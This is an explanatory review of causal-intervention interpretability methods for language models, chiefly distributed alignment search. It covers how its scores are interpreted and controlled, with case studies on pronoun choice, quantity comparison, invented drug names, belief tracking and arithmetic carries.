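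Boguraev and Mahowald explored what one GPT-2 direction encodes by projecting 100,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg books onto it, at the word "and" or the token in its place. Passages such as "crept up and stolen" fell near the acceptable end, and passages such as "meat and bread" fell near the unacceptable end. The researchers propose that the model distinguishes an "and" that links steps of one event from an "and" that lists things. But in the training phrases, "and" usually follows an object noun in the unacceptable cases and a word like "up" or "back" in the acceptable ones. The direction may therefore partly reflect the preceding word, and the researchers say they can't rule out such surface cues.

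### Transfer between languages

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* extends the transfer test to fifteen languages and four models of about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. It covers subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender ("Mary lied because she") and missing objects in embedded questions. If Italian and Bulgarian share a variable for agreement, for example, intervening on a direction trained on Italian should also change the verb's number in Bulgarian.

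Transfer between languages exceeded transfer to unrelated phenomena and to arbitrary labels in every model and at every position tested. Transfer between languages with different scripts also exceeded these controls. Belonging to the same language family helped only in some cases. Syntactic distance, based on a database of grammatical features, predicted transfer more consistently, with each standard deviation of distance lowering the score by 0.32 to 1.04.

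The templates in different languages are close translations, so a direction might match translated words instead of a grammatical feature. The researchers tested this by changing the expected continuations, for example from "is" and "are" to "has" and "have". Transfer remained above both controls for agreement, but for missing objects it was mostly not significantly better than transfer to arbitrary labels. The input sentences stayed the same, so this test is easier than Kumon and Yanaka's, which used new vocabulary and templates.

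The researchers also argue that translation alone would not make transfer depend on grammatical distance. This argument is weaker, because they found that grammatically similar languages also share more tokens and related words. The pattern also does not require a variable that the model uses. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) found the same pattern with probes of grammaticality in seventeen languages, where transfer accuracy fell as distance grew (correlation −0.66). Four of those probes were no better than chance in their own language, so their transfer scores are not evidence for or against sharing.

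Training data mattered less than the English results on rare constructions might suggest. In mGPT, the one model whose training data are public, languages that were better sources of transfer were also better targets, and they tended to be grammatically similar to many others. The number of training documents in a language correlated weakly with how good a source and target it was for agreement and missing objects (0.23 and 0.20), but strongly for pronoun gender (0.72). All of these correlations are uncertain because each phenomenon covered only 7 to 13 languages.

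Even reliable transfer can leave much of a language's grammar untested. English distinguishes singular from plural, while Arabic also has a dual for exactly two things. A direction learned from English might transfer poorly to Arabic because of this extra category, but we couldn't tell from the score alone how the model represents the dual.

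## Variables found in instruction-tuned models: reference, quantities, beliefs and arithmetic

The grammatical studies mostly used base models, which have only learned to predict text. Instruction-tuned models have also been trained to follow requests, so researchers can give them a task directly, as in the Alpaca study. In 2025 and 2026, researchers searched such models for the variables used to choose a pronoun, compare quantities, judge a drug name and report a character's belief. A search for the carry in written-out addition failed.

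### Three explanations of a pronoun

Suppose a technician says they are tired, a customer is cheerful because she slept well, and the technician then says that ___ has finished the repair. The right pronoun is "they". A model that repeats the latest pronoun would choose "she", and one that goes by stereotype would choose "he". *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* turns these possibilities into three high-level models, each with one three-valued variable:

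- Group binding: the pronoun that the text has linked to the technician.
- Recency: the pronoun that occurred last.
- Stereotype: the pronoun that the model prefers for the occupation when it has no context.

Gautam and colleagues had proposed the three explanations in 2024 based on the outputs of language models. Unlike the four hypotheses about Alpaca, these explanations give different answers even without a swap.

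The researchers ran Boundless DAS on six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, at the last token of the prompt and in every second layer. The models chose the right pronoun in 52 to 94% of cases without the customer, but in 43 to 80% with the customer. The best IIA was 0.62 to 1.00 for group binding, 0.64 to 1.00 for recency and 0.60 to 0.90 for stereotype. The paper gives no subspace sizes, and its text and tables are inconsistent about some of the best layers.

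The three explanations often predict the same pronoun, so high scores for all three variables don't show that there are three subspaces. The researchers therefore built three datasets, each designed to distinguish one explanation from the other two, and tested every learned rotation on all of them. In Gemma-2-9B, the recency rotation scored 0.99, 0.12 and 0.00 on the three datasets, and the stereotype rotation scored 0.14, 0.70 and 0.70. The rotations for group binding and stereotype tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, which supports two separable subspaces better than the three the researchers report.

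Even the evidence for recency may be flawed. In the printed example from the dataset where recency did best, the source contains only "he", but the label for the most recent pronoun is "she", which comes from the base. If the other labels follow this example, a model that repeats the last pronoun could pass the test without a swap.

The researchers also predicted the pronoun probabilities of ten models from a weighted combination of the three explanations. The similarity between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. They describe this as explaining 91 to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, but recency alone reached 0.856 to 0.985. Leaving out group binding lowered the similarity by at most 0.024. Intervening on a group-binding subspace can therefore change the answer even though the variable adds little to predictions of the models' normal behaviour.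 This may be partly because a subspace at the last token can pass the intervention test by carrying the chosen pronoun itself.

Experiments on attention heads give separate evidence that two ways of copying a pronoun compete. Switching off 11 heads that retrieve the technician's own pronoun cut OLMo-2-1B's accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off one head that repeats the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90%.

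### Is 110 cm larger than 1.2 m?

To compare two quantities, a model has to combine each number with its unit. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the sizes of the units, the first quantity is larger when

$$(\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2) > 0 .$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number difference is 1.96 and the unit difference is −2, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* mostly covers base models. The researchers ran DAS on only one instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B, and the scores below come from its base version.

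The researchers ran a regression analysis of the model's preferences before choosing variables for DAS. For quantities within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the exact margin between them explained only 2% of the variation in preference. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. The researchers then used the number difference and the unit difference as the two variables. The main rival high-level model converts both quantities to a common unit and compares them.

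Both models always give the correct answer, so the researchers used two sources to distinguish them. Suppose the first source asks about 2 km and 5 m, and the second asks about 3 m and 4 m. One model combines the number difference from the first source (2 is less than 5) with the unit difference from the second (none), so the second quantity is larger. The rival model compares the converted first quantity from the first source (2 km) with the converted second quantity from the second source (4 m), so the first quantity is larger.

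Each variable got 512 of the 2,560 dimensions at the last token of the second unit. With the two differences as variables, IIA was about 0.88 at layer 8 and between 0.92 and 0.96 at layer 20, depending on the random seed. Chance was 0.5. When the researchers gave every hypothesis the same bases and target answers, the two differences averaged 0.89 over three layers, against 0.81 for converted quantities. Accuracy fell to chance when they kept the rotation but swapped the sources of the two subspaces, so the two subspaces hold different information. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, the two differences also scored highest in most layers.

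The swaps give less support to the word "heuristics" in the title, because their labels come from the exact differences, which together always give the correct answer. A model that stored only which number and which unit was larger could not determine the answer when the two conflict. The evidence for crude cues comes from the regressions, and the researchers accept that exact and heuristic computation may coexist.

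### Made-up drug names

Many drug names have a standard ending that marks their class, such as "-cillin" for certain antibiotics. *What's in a Name?* attached real endings to invented stems to make names such as "dimicillin", then asked OLMo-3-7B-Instruct what each one is. The options were the definition that fits the ending, two unrelated definitions and "non-existent drug".

Copying whole activations at the last token of the name had already shown strong effects, roughly in layers 2 to 10. The researchers then trained a single direction per layer at that token. They paired invented names with the same ending, where the model accepted one name and rejected the other, so the variable is in effect binary. The training target was the model's own distribution over the four options in the source run, rather than labels from a separate high-level model.

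The swap worked best in layers 7 to 10. It reduced the KL divergence from the source's distribution by about 85%, but the source's top answer ranked first after the swap in only 45% of cases. The lead of the fitting definition over its strongest rival changed by about 0.6, so a definition that led by 0.8 would still be ahead after the swap.

The researchers then pushed activations along the layer-8 direction without using a source. At a strength of 5, this changed the answer to "non-existent drug" for 84% of strongly accepted names and to the fitting definition for 76% of strongly rejected names. Pushing along a random direction or a direction learned at layer 23 had almost no effect. Pushing along the difference between the average activations of accepted and rejected names flipped only 30%, compared with 76% for the learned direction.

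The researchers interpret the direction as representing the model's reliance on the ending. Both names in a training pair have the same ending, so the swap can't be transferring the ending itself. But the direction might also encode whether the whole name looks familiar, and these pairs can't distinguish the two.

It is also unclear how much such a direction matters outside the task used to find it. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) searched seven instruction-tuned models for a binary variable that distinguishes literal from metaphorical sentences. When the models labelled sentences, subspaces of 16 or 32 dimensions at the sentence's full stop reached an IIA of 0.64 to 0.84. When the models explained an adjective in their own words, steering with the same subspaces turned 12 to 47% of literal explanations into metaphorical ones, but only 9 to 19% of metaphorical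 explanations into literal ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may represent metaphor elsewhere when they generate text.

### Pointers to what a character believes

Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, then asked it what one of them believes a container holds. They propose a high-level model in which every character, container and drink has an ordering ID that records whether it came first or second. Given a question about Carla and the cup, this model finds the matching drink's ID, "second", and uses it to retrieve the word "coffee".

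Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. The model stores information it may need later, called the payload, next to an address. A pointer at a later token matches the address, and attention brings the payload forward. In the last step, the pointer and the address are copies of the drink's ordering ID, and the payload is the drink itself.

To separate pointer from payload, they used a source story with the characters in reverse order and different drinks. Suppose the base answer is "coffee", the second drink in its story, and the source answer is "tea", the first drink in its story. Copying the payload should give "tea", but copying the pointer should give "beer", the first drink in the base story, which neither run gives without an intervention.

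At the last token of the prompt, copying from layers 34 to 52 consistently gave "beer". After layer 56, copying gave "tea" in all 80 pairs. The model therefore seems to fetch the drink between layers 52 and 56. Swaps at the drinks' own tokens supported the earlier step. Copying addresses and payloads there in layers 33 to 38 redirected the model to the other drink.

Prakash and colleagues found the subspaces with a mask over fixed directions rather than a DAS rotation. Copying the whole activation had the same effect in these layers, so the evidence for a pointer comes mainly from the choice of stories. The researchers found similar behaviour in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and on another set of belief stories.

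With only two drinks, however, "first" can't be distinguished from any other label that separates them. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* cites work by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2026) in which a purely positional explanation did worse as the number of entities grew.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, applied DAS to Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, which they do not describe as instruction-tuned. In the prompts, a cup is one colour in reality and another in a painting, in someone's belief or in the past. A subspace of at most four dimensions controlled which of the two colours the model named. Subspaces trained on one kind of context also worked on the others, which suggests that these models don't treat belief as a special case. In Qwen the subspace was at layer 34 of 36, so what it encodes may be close to the answer itself.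 In the other two models it was a little past the middle.

### The carry that the search did not find

Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* examines checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct that write out their working for addition. Dalton ran Boundless DAS on the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and on the final one, which had also been through preference training and reinforcement learning.

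The binary variable is the carry into the tens or hundreds column. In 2,347 + 1,225, the units add up to 12, so the tens column receives a carry and the answer is 3,572. If the carry is swapped in from a source whose units add up to 2, it becomes 0 and the model should write 3,562. Dalton chose pairs in which the previous column produced the same digit and the change affected only one digit of the answer. A swap counted as a success only if the whole answer was right.

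The search covered layers 7, 15, 23 and 31 at two places in the written working: after the previous column and just before the target column. It selected layer 7, just before the target column, for both checkpoints. The table gives the results for 64 held-out pairs.

| Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Whole answer as predicted (IIA) | 1.6% | 12.5% |
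| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

In the first checkpoint, the swap often disturbed other digits, but it changed the target digit as predicted in only one pair. The search therefore found no subspace that controls the carry, even with about half the space available, and we can reject any claim that the subspaces it selected represent the carry.

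The model may still have a carry variable, since 1,024 training pairs are few for such a large rotation. Dalton reports accuracy on the tuning and held-out pairs but not on the training pairs. High training accuracy would point to overfitting, while low accuracy would mean that the search could not fit even its training pairs. Finding some other variable with the same data and settings would also have shown that the procedure works on this model.

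The variable may also be spread over several tokens. If the written working includes the carried 1, later tokens can read it from that text, and a swap at one token leaves the text unchanged. Dalton tried to address this by copying the full activations of the eight tokens before the target column, at layer 27. None of the 64 pairs produced the predicted answer, but the written carry could lie outside those eight tokens.

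Probes provide only limited evidence of a carry at the tested site. At the end of the prompt, they predicted incoming carries with 71 to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the working, their accuracy was only 57% and 61%. Moving activations along the probes' directions had no more effect than moving them in random directions.

The difference between the checkpoints is also only weak evidence that later training made the carry easier to isolate, because it amounts to eight successes against one, each from a single selected search. The DAS result can neither rule out nor support a non-linear encoding.

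DAS also did poorly on the carry in Gemma-2-2B, so the difficulty is not specific to this model. But DAS can find carries in principle, as it did in the small recurrent network that adds 4-bit numbers.

### What can be compared

The IIA scores in these studies have different starting points. The fourth column gives the score for a swap that changes nothing.

| Task | Values of each variable | Dimensions per variable | Score with no change | IIA | Origin of the hypothesis |
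|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 3 | not given | varies | 0.60–1.00 | earlier study of outputs |
| Quantities (base model) | many | 512 | 0.5 | 0.88–0.96 | regression on the same task |
| Drug names | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | after copying activations |
| Metaphor | 2 | 16 or 32 | 0 | 0.64–0.84 | proposed beforehand |
| Beliefs, final drink | 2 per story | mask over up to 500 directions | 0 | 1.00 | after tracing information flow |
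| Carries | 2 | about 2,100 | 0 | 0.02 and 0.13 | standard method of addition |

The 0.45 for drug names is therefore a larger effect than a comparison with the quantity scores suggests. The carry test was also the strictest, since the whole answer had to be right.

The subspace sizes have little to do with how many values a variable has. The carry and the acceptance of a drug name are both binary, but the search for the carry used about 2,100 dimensions and the search for the acceptance used one. The researchers chose the size for quantities, drug names and metaphors. For quantities, the hypotheses ranked the same when the researchers varied the total from 256 to 2,048 dimensions, so 512 is not an estimate of how much space a number difference needs.

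Exploring a model before choosing the variable makes the search more likely to succeed, but also makes it a less independent test of the hypothesis. For example, the regressions on quantities used the same prompts and models as the later swaps. The carry variable came from the column method of addition taught at school, and nobody had shown beforehand that OLMo uses that method. If a model adds correctly using different intermediate variables, even a perfect search for this carry would fail.

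## Scoring a subspace: accuracy, isolation and partial success

An IIA of 0.70 can be good evidence on one set of input pairs and no evidence on another, because the sets differ in how often a swap should change the answer. To interpret a score, we need to know what a useless swap and a perfect swap would score on the same pairs.

### What a swap that does nothing scores

Let $q$ be the share of pairs whose counterfactual label equals the correct answer to the base input. If the network makes no mistakes, a swap that does nothing matches the label in exactly these pairs and scores $q$. Now suppose the network answers yes or no and is right on a share $a$ of inputs. When it gets a base input wrong, its unchanged answer still matches the label if the swap should have reversed the correct answer. If mistakes are equally common in both kinds of pairs, doing nothing scores

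$$\mathrm{IIA}_0 = aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

With many possible answers, the second term almost disappears, because a wrong answer seldom happens to be the label.

Any IIA is a mix of two success rates:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = q\,s + (1-q)\,c .$$

Here $s$ is the success rate on pairs where the answer should stay the same, and $c$ is the success rate on pairs where it should change. The table shows what an IIA of 0.70 implies about $c$, assuming the network makes no mistakes and the swap never disturbs an answer that should stay the same.

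| Share of pairs whose label stays the same | Score for doing nothing | Success on pairs that should change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | none possible |

The last row has the same share as the AND network's sixteen pairs, where a swap of $V_1$ that scored 0.70 would be worse than no swap. Different failures can also produce the same score. If half the labels stay the same, a swap that makes 90% of the required changes but wrongly changes half of the other answers also scores 0.70, so $c$ and $s$ are worth reporting separately.

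In the Alpaca study, a random rotation scored about 0.60 for the midpoint and whole-range models and about 0.50 for the other two. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the swap should flip the label. If swapping under a random rotation has no effect on the output, the formula with $a = 0.85$ implies that about 64% of swaps should leave the label unchanged for the first two models.

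A swap that carries no variable can also score better than no swap, by pushing the network toward the more common answer. In one of the study's checks, always giving the most frequent label would have scored 0.66. If the labels for the two rejected models are similarly unbalanced, their scores of 0.70 and 0.72 look even weaker.

### The ceiling set by the network's mistakes

A perfect swap would put the network in the state it would have for an input that combines the base with the source's value of the variable. The network would then make mistakes about as often as it usually does. If the high-level model never makes mistakes, task accuracy is therefore an approximate ceiling, and we can place a score between the two reference points:

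$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA} - \text{baseline}}{\text{task accuracy} - \text{baseline}} .$$

In Alpaca, the causal model with both bounds scored 0.83 at layer 10, at the token just after the price. A random rotation at the same site scored 0.53, so the learned subspace closes 94% of the gap between the random rotation's score and the task accuracy of 0.85.

IIA can exceed this ceiling, as Alpaca's did, if the source supplies a clearer value than the base had. Cross-entropy training can also make the swap's effect strong enough to correct an answer the network would have got wrong. So a score well above task accuracy is a reason to check whether the swap is driving the output directly.

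Many researchers avoid the problem by discarding inputs that the network gets wrong. *MIB* drops a pair if the model fails on either the base or the source. The swap can still combine two easy inputs into a hard case, so the ceiling may be below 1.00. On inputs that Alpaca gets right, for example, the best IIA was 0.88. Filtering also limits the conclusion to cases where the model succeeds.

### Scores that count partial effects

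IIA counts only whether the answer flips. Graded scores measure how far the swap moved it. Let $y_b$ be the base's answer and $y_s$ the answer that the swap should produce. The network's preference for the old answer before and after the swap is

$$L = \log\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)}, \qquad L^* = \log\frac{p^*(y_b)}{p^*(y_s)} .$$

The log odds ratio that Arora and colleagues use in *CausalGym* is $L - L^*$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, divide the same quantity by the starting preference to get the fractional logit difference decrease:

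$$\mathrm{FLDD} = \frac{L - L^*}{L} = 1 - \frac{L^*}{L} .$$

Logits are the network's raw scores for each token, and the difference between two tokens' logits equals the log odds of one token against the other. An FLDD of 0% means no effect, and 100% means that the two answers have become equally likely. If the network initially prefers $y_b$, its preference flips only when FLDD exceeds 100%. The scores can disagree, as two invented cases show.

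| Odds of old answer to new, before | After | Log odds ratio | FLDD | Preference flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 4.61 | 67% | no |
| 3 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 0.81 | 200% | yes |

The first swap scores far higher on the log odds ratio, but the second scores higher on FLDD and IIA. A swap gets a higher log odds ratio when the network starts out confident. FLDD corrects for this but becomes unstable when $L$ is close to zero.

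Makelov and colleagues found the same disagreement in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary and John. They swapped the position of the repeated name between two sentences that differ only in the order of the names. The model should then answer "John", although it normally answers "Mary" for both sentences, with an average preference of 33 to 1.

| What the swap replaced, at the last token | FLDD | Answers flipped |
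|---|---|---|
| All hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0% |
| One DAS direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One DAS direction in that residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The direction that most shifts later attention between the names | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The DAS direction in the MLP almost always fails when scored by IIA, but it removes nearly half of the model's preference as measured by FLDD. Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD because several components often contribute to the same signal. Three components that each removed half of the preference would reliably flip the answer if patched together, yet each would have an IIA near zero when tested alone. This argument is weaker for the residual stream, which carries the combined output of all earlier layers. A large effect also doesn't show that the network normally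 uses a direction, and Makelov and colleagues argue that GPT-2 doesn't use the one in the MLP.

They say that an average FLDD above 100% means that more than half of the answers flip. The last row of their table is a counterexample, with an average of 111.5% but only 45.1% of answers flipped. A few pairs with very large drops can raise the average without flipping most answers, so it helps to report both scores.

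### Which data the score comes from

A subspace can fit the words or sentence patterns it was trained on, so researchers score it on new pairs, though how much these differ from the training pairs varies. In *CausalGym*, Arora and colleagues tested each direction on 100 pairs that did not overlap with the 400 training pairs, but both sets came from the same templates and word lists. The private test set that *MIB* uses for the sentences about Mary and John contains names and objects that are not in its public data. This harder test matters because the *CausalGym* directions failed on new vocabulary.

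Choosing the site also requires separate data. Suppose 32 layers all have a true IIA of 0.70, and a researcher scores each on 100 pairs. The scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so the best of 32 independent scores would average about 0.79. With 1,000 pairs, it would average about 0.73. The inflation is smaller in practice, because all layers are usually scored on the same pairs and their errors are correlated. A researcher can avoid this inflation by choosing the layer on a validation set and scoring only that layer on the test set. This is still not routine. For example, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* reports the highest score over layers on its 100 held-out pairs.

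Researchers should also choose the best random seed on separate data. Reporting the mean and spread across seeds also shows how reliably the method finds a good subspace. For example, three runs that score 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60 have a mean of only 0.70.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

IIA tests isolation only if the pairs include cases where changing too much would produce a wrong answer. Suppose a subspace is supposed to hold a city's continent. Copying everything about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris would change the continent from Europe to Asia, just as swapping only the continent would, so questions about continents can't distinguish the two. The test must also include a question about which language people in Paris speak, and the answer should still be French.

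Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned this into a benchmark with five types of entity.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 |
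| Physical object | biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

For a subspace that should hold attribute $A$, the Cause score is the share of swaps that produce the source's value on prompts about $A$. The Isolate score is the share that keep the base's value on prompts about another attribute, averaged over the other attributes. The final score, Disentangle, is the mean of the two.

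Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Multi-task DAS adds the second demand to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A' \neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A') .$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attributes. Each term is a cross-entropy. The label is the source's value of $A$ in the first term and the base's value of $A'$ in the others.

Huang and colleagues compared methods on Llama2-7B, at the last token of the entity's name. One test used new entities in familiar templates, and the other used familiar entities in new templates. They report results for the layer that scored best on the test data.

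| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Mask over neurons, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder represents an activation using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The learned mask selects which individual neurons to swap.

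Several methods score no better than leaving the model unchanged, which scores about 50. Multi-task DAS covers only 20% of the distance from 50 to 100 on new entities and 31% on new templates. Sun and colleagues later reported higher scores with HyperDAS, but on a different model.

With ordinary DAS, swapping the continent subspace also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS, which also trains the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged, largely removed such side effects, but it could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than from one training objective. If Llama computes a city's language from its country, swapping the country should also change the language. In that case, the high-level model is wrong to treat the attributes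 as independent, and a low Isolate score is the correct result.

Separation also depends on the layer. For the country of a city, Cause was already fairly high at layer 8, but Isolate was 0.5. Isolate rose to 0.8 at layer 16, where the combined score was highest.

### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark found

*MIB* compared DAS with masks over neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoder features, and with copying whole activations. DAS had the best main score in 19 of 20 combinations of task, model and variable. The exception was the carry in Gemma-2-2B, where a mask over neurons scored 33% and DAS 31%. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons. *MIB* describes the success of DAS as unsurprising, because only DAS uses the high-level model to construct its features. The other methods at most use it to choose among existing features.

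DAS's result for the carry is weak compared with doing nothing. The swap always requires a new answer in half of the pairs and about half the time in the rest, so doing nothing should score about 25%, six points below DAS's score in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, DAS scored 54%, which is a real but partial effect.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which one team extended DAS with non-linear functions. The simpler extension scored 70 to 84% on RAVEL's city attributes in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 58 to 75% for DAS, but it did no better than DAS on the carry variable. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

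### Taking a middling score apart

When a score falls between the baseline and the ceiling, the first things to check are the two success rates $c$ and $s$. If the swap seldom makes the required changes but leaves other answers alone, the subspace may be too small or at the wrong site. If the swap changes answers that should stay the same, the subspace may be too large. Huang and colleagues found that larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Isolate on RAVEL. Rerunning the search with more seeds can show whether the search itself failed. If none of this helps, the high-level model may be right for some inputs and wrong for others.

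Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find those inputs.

1. Keep only inputs that the network gets right.
2. Find a candidate alignment with a middling IIA.
3. Swap between every two inputs in both directions, and link them if both results match the high-level model. Then search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the possible links exist.
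4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, and test the alignment on the inputs it selects.

The third step takes a lot of compute, since 1,000 inputs require almost a million swaps. The fourth step is needed because the search selects inputs for which the swaps worked, so a high IIA on those same inputs is to be expected.

Li and colleagues first tried the method on a small GPT-2 they had trained to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each part is true half the time. DAS found a subspace for the final answer at an early site, with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two buckets depending on whether "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was true, which suggests the subspace holds only $o_3$.

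A short calculation supports this reading. Two random inputs give "$o_1$ and $o_2$" the same value in 62.5% of pairs. Swapping $o_3$ always gives the predicted answer in those pairs, and does so half the time in the others. A perfect subspace for $o_3$ would therefore score 0.81 as a subspace for the final answer, close to the observed 0.78, while making no swap would score 0.53. Li and colleagues then added "$o_1$ and $o_2$" to the high-level model as a variable and repeated the procedure, which separated $o_1$ from $o_2$. The result also ruled out an equivalent formula, "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)".

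The second test examined the hypothesis that Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds the right group by its position, using prompts with ten groups of the form "John fills a cup with beer". Li and colleagues copied whole activations at layer 15, and only 24% of input pairs were linked. The hypothesis held mainly for the first three groups and the last one, a pattern that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by hand. On new inputs, a classifier based on position selected a bucket with an IIA of 90%, and one based on sparse autoencoder features reached 98%. These are strong results if the four positions are equally common, because making no intervention would then score only about 25% in such a bucket.

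The third test also gave a high IIA within buckets, but it is much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues trained multi-task DAS to isolate the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B, and its IIA on held-out data was 14.3%. The method found one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages without representing language in general. But when both cities in a pair have the same language, the label never changes, so a swap that did nothing would score close to 100%. Doing nothing also satisfies the isolation half of the training loss, so the subspace may have little effect on language. One of the two buckets in the first test has the same weakness, because the answer is always true when "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true. The do-nothing score therefore has to be recalculated for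 each bucket.

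## Controls for a search that can fit structure to almost any network

A swap can score far above the do-nothing baseline even if the network never uses the subspace for the task. DAS trains the subspace to produce the right outputs, and a large network has so many directions that some may produce them by chance. Researchers therefore repeat the swap or the whole search in conditions where a real variable can't explain success, to find out how much of the score the search could have achieved without one.

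### Random rotations

The simplest control replaces the learned rotation with a random one. In the Alpaca study, this lowered IIA from 0.83 to 0.53 at layer 10 in the position just after the price, and Wu and colleagues saw large drops at other positions too. The choice of directions clearly matters, but this control is a weak test. The successful subspaces covered only 5 to 10% of the activation, and swapping a random subspace of that size is close to swapping nothing. A random rotation also isn't trained, so it can't show what training would achieve without a real variable to find.

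### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has not learned any algorithm for the task, so a high IIA there must come from the search. Geiger and colleagues froze untrained networks that performed at chance on the hierarchical equality task, kept the input at 16 numbers, and varied the width of the hidden layer. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input.

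They had expected this, because more neurons give the search more random structure to use. Each neuron in a random layer computes a different non-linear function of the input, and with enough neurons, some weighted sum of their outputs will roughly track whether two objects match. A wider layer also gives the search more free parameters.

Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. This is reassuring for the small networks in their main experiment, but less so for language models, whose activations have thousands of dimensions even when a task's inputs differ in only a few numbers, as in the price task.

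Wu and colleagues tried the same control on a LLaMA-7B with random weights, which got almost none of the price questions right. After Boundless DAS in the first layer, IIA ranged from 0 to 69%, depending on the token. Always giving the more common answer would score 66%, and the remaining three points could easily come from picking the best token. Without an intervention, this model would score about zero, so the search had found a way to make it answer "yes" or "no", but not to tell the two cases apart. The search could also make the model produce "dog" and "give".

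The learned subspace then scored 0% on every transfer test. Alpaca's subspaces had kept an IIA of at least 0.83 with a new price range, irrelevant sentences and different answer words. This contrast is better evidence for the Alpaca result than the comparison with a random rotation.

The subspace also scored 0% in a second untrained LLaMA with a different random seed, but this result is less informative. Nothing makes two separately initialized networks use the same axes, so even a genuine subspace from one trained network would probably fail in another.

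This control covered only the first layer, while Alpaca's checks were clearest around layer 10. Wu and colleagues expect chance structure to be more common in very large models. A trained model also gives the search more to exploit than an untrained one, because it can already answer "yes" and "no" and holds a lot of organized information that it may not use for the task.

### Changing the labels

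A label control keeps the trained network and the input pairs but changes the outputs the search has to produce. Sutter and colleagues trace the idea to Hewitt and Liang's 2019 work on probes, which measured how much a probe could memorize.

In *CausalGym*, Arora and colleagues replaced the two correct continuations with "dog" and "give". For subject–verb agreement, one word stands for a singular subject and the other for a plural one. The inputs still differ in number, but the network would not normally use that difference to choose between these words. The control score therefore measures how well a trained method can connect information already in the network to an arbitrary output. DAS scored well even on this control, and that ability accounted for much of its lead over the other methods.

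Boguraev and Mahowald instead flipped the labels in their study of islands. Normally, a full stop follows "I know what she smiled at" and "it" follows "I know that she smiled at", so the control has to learn the opposite. They trained a control at every layer and position, subtracted its score from the score with the real labels, and averaged the difference over five seeds.

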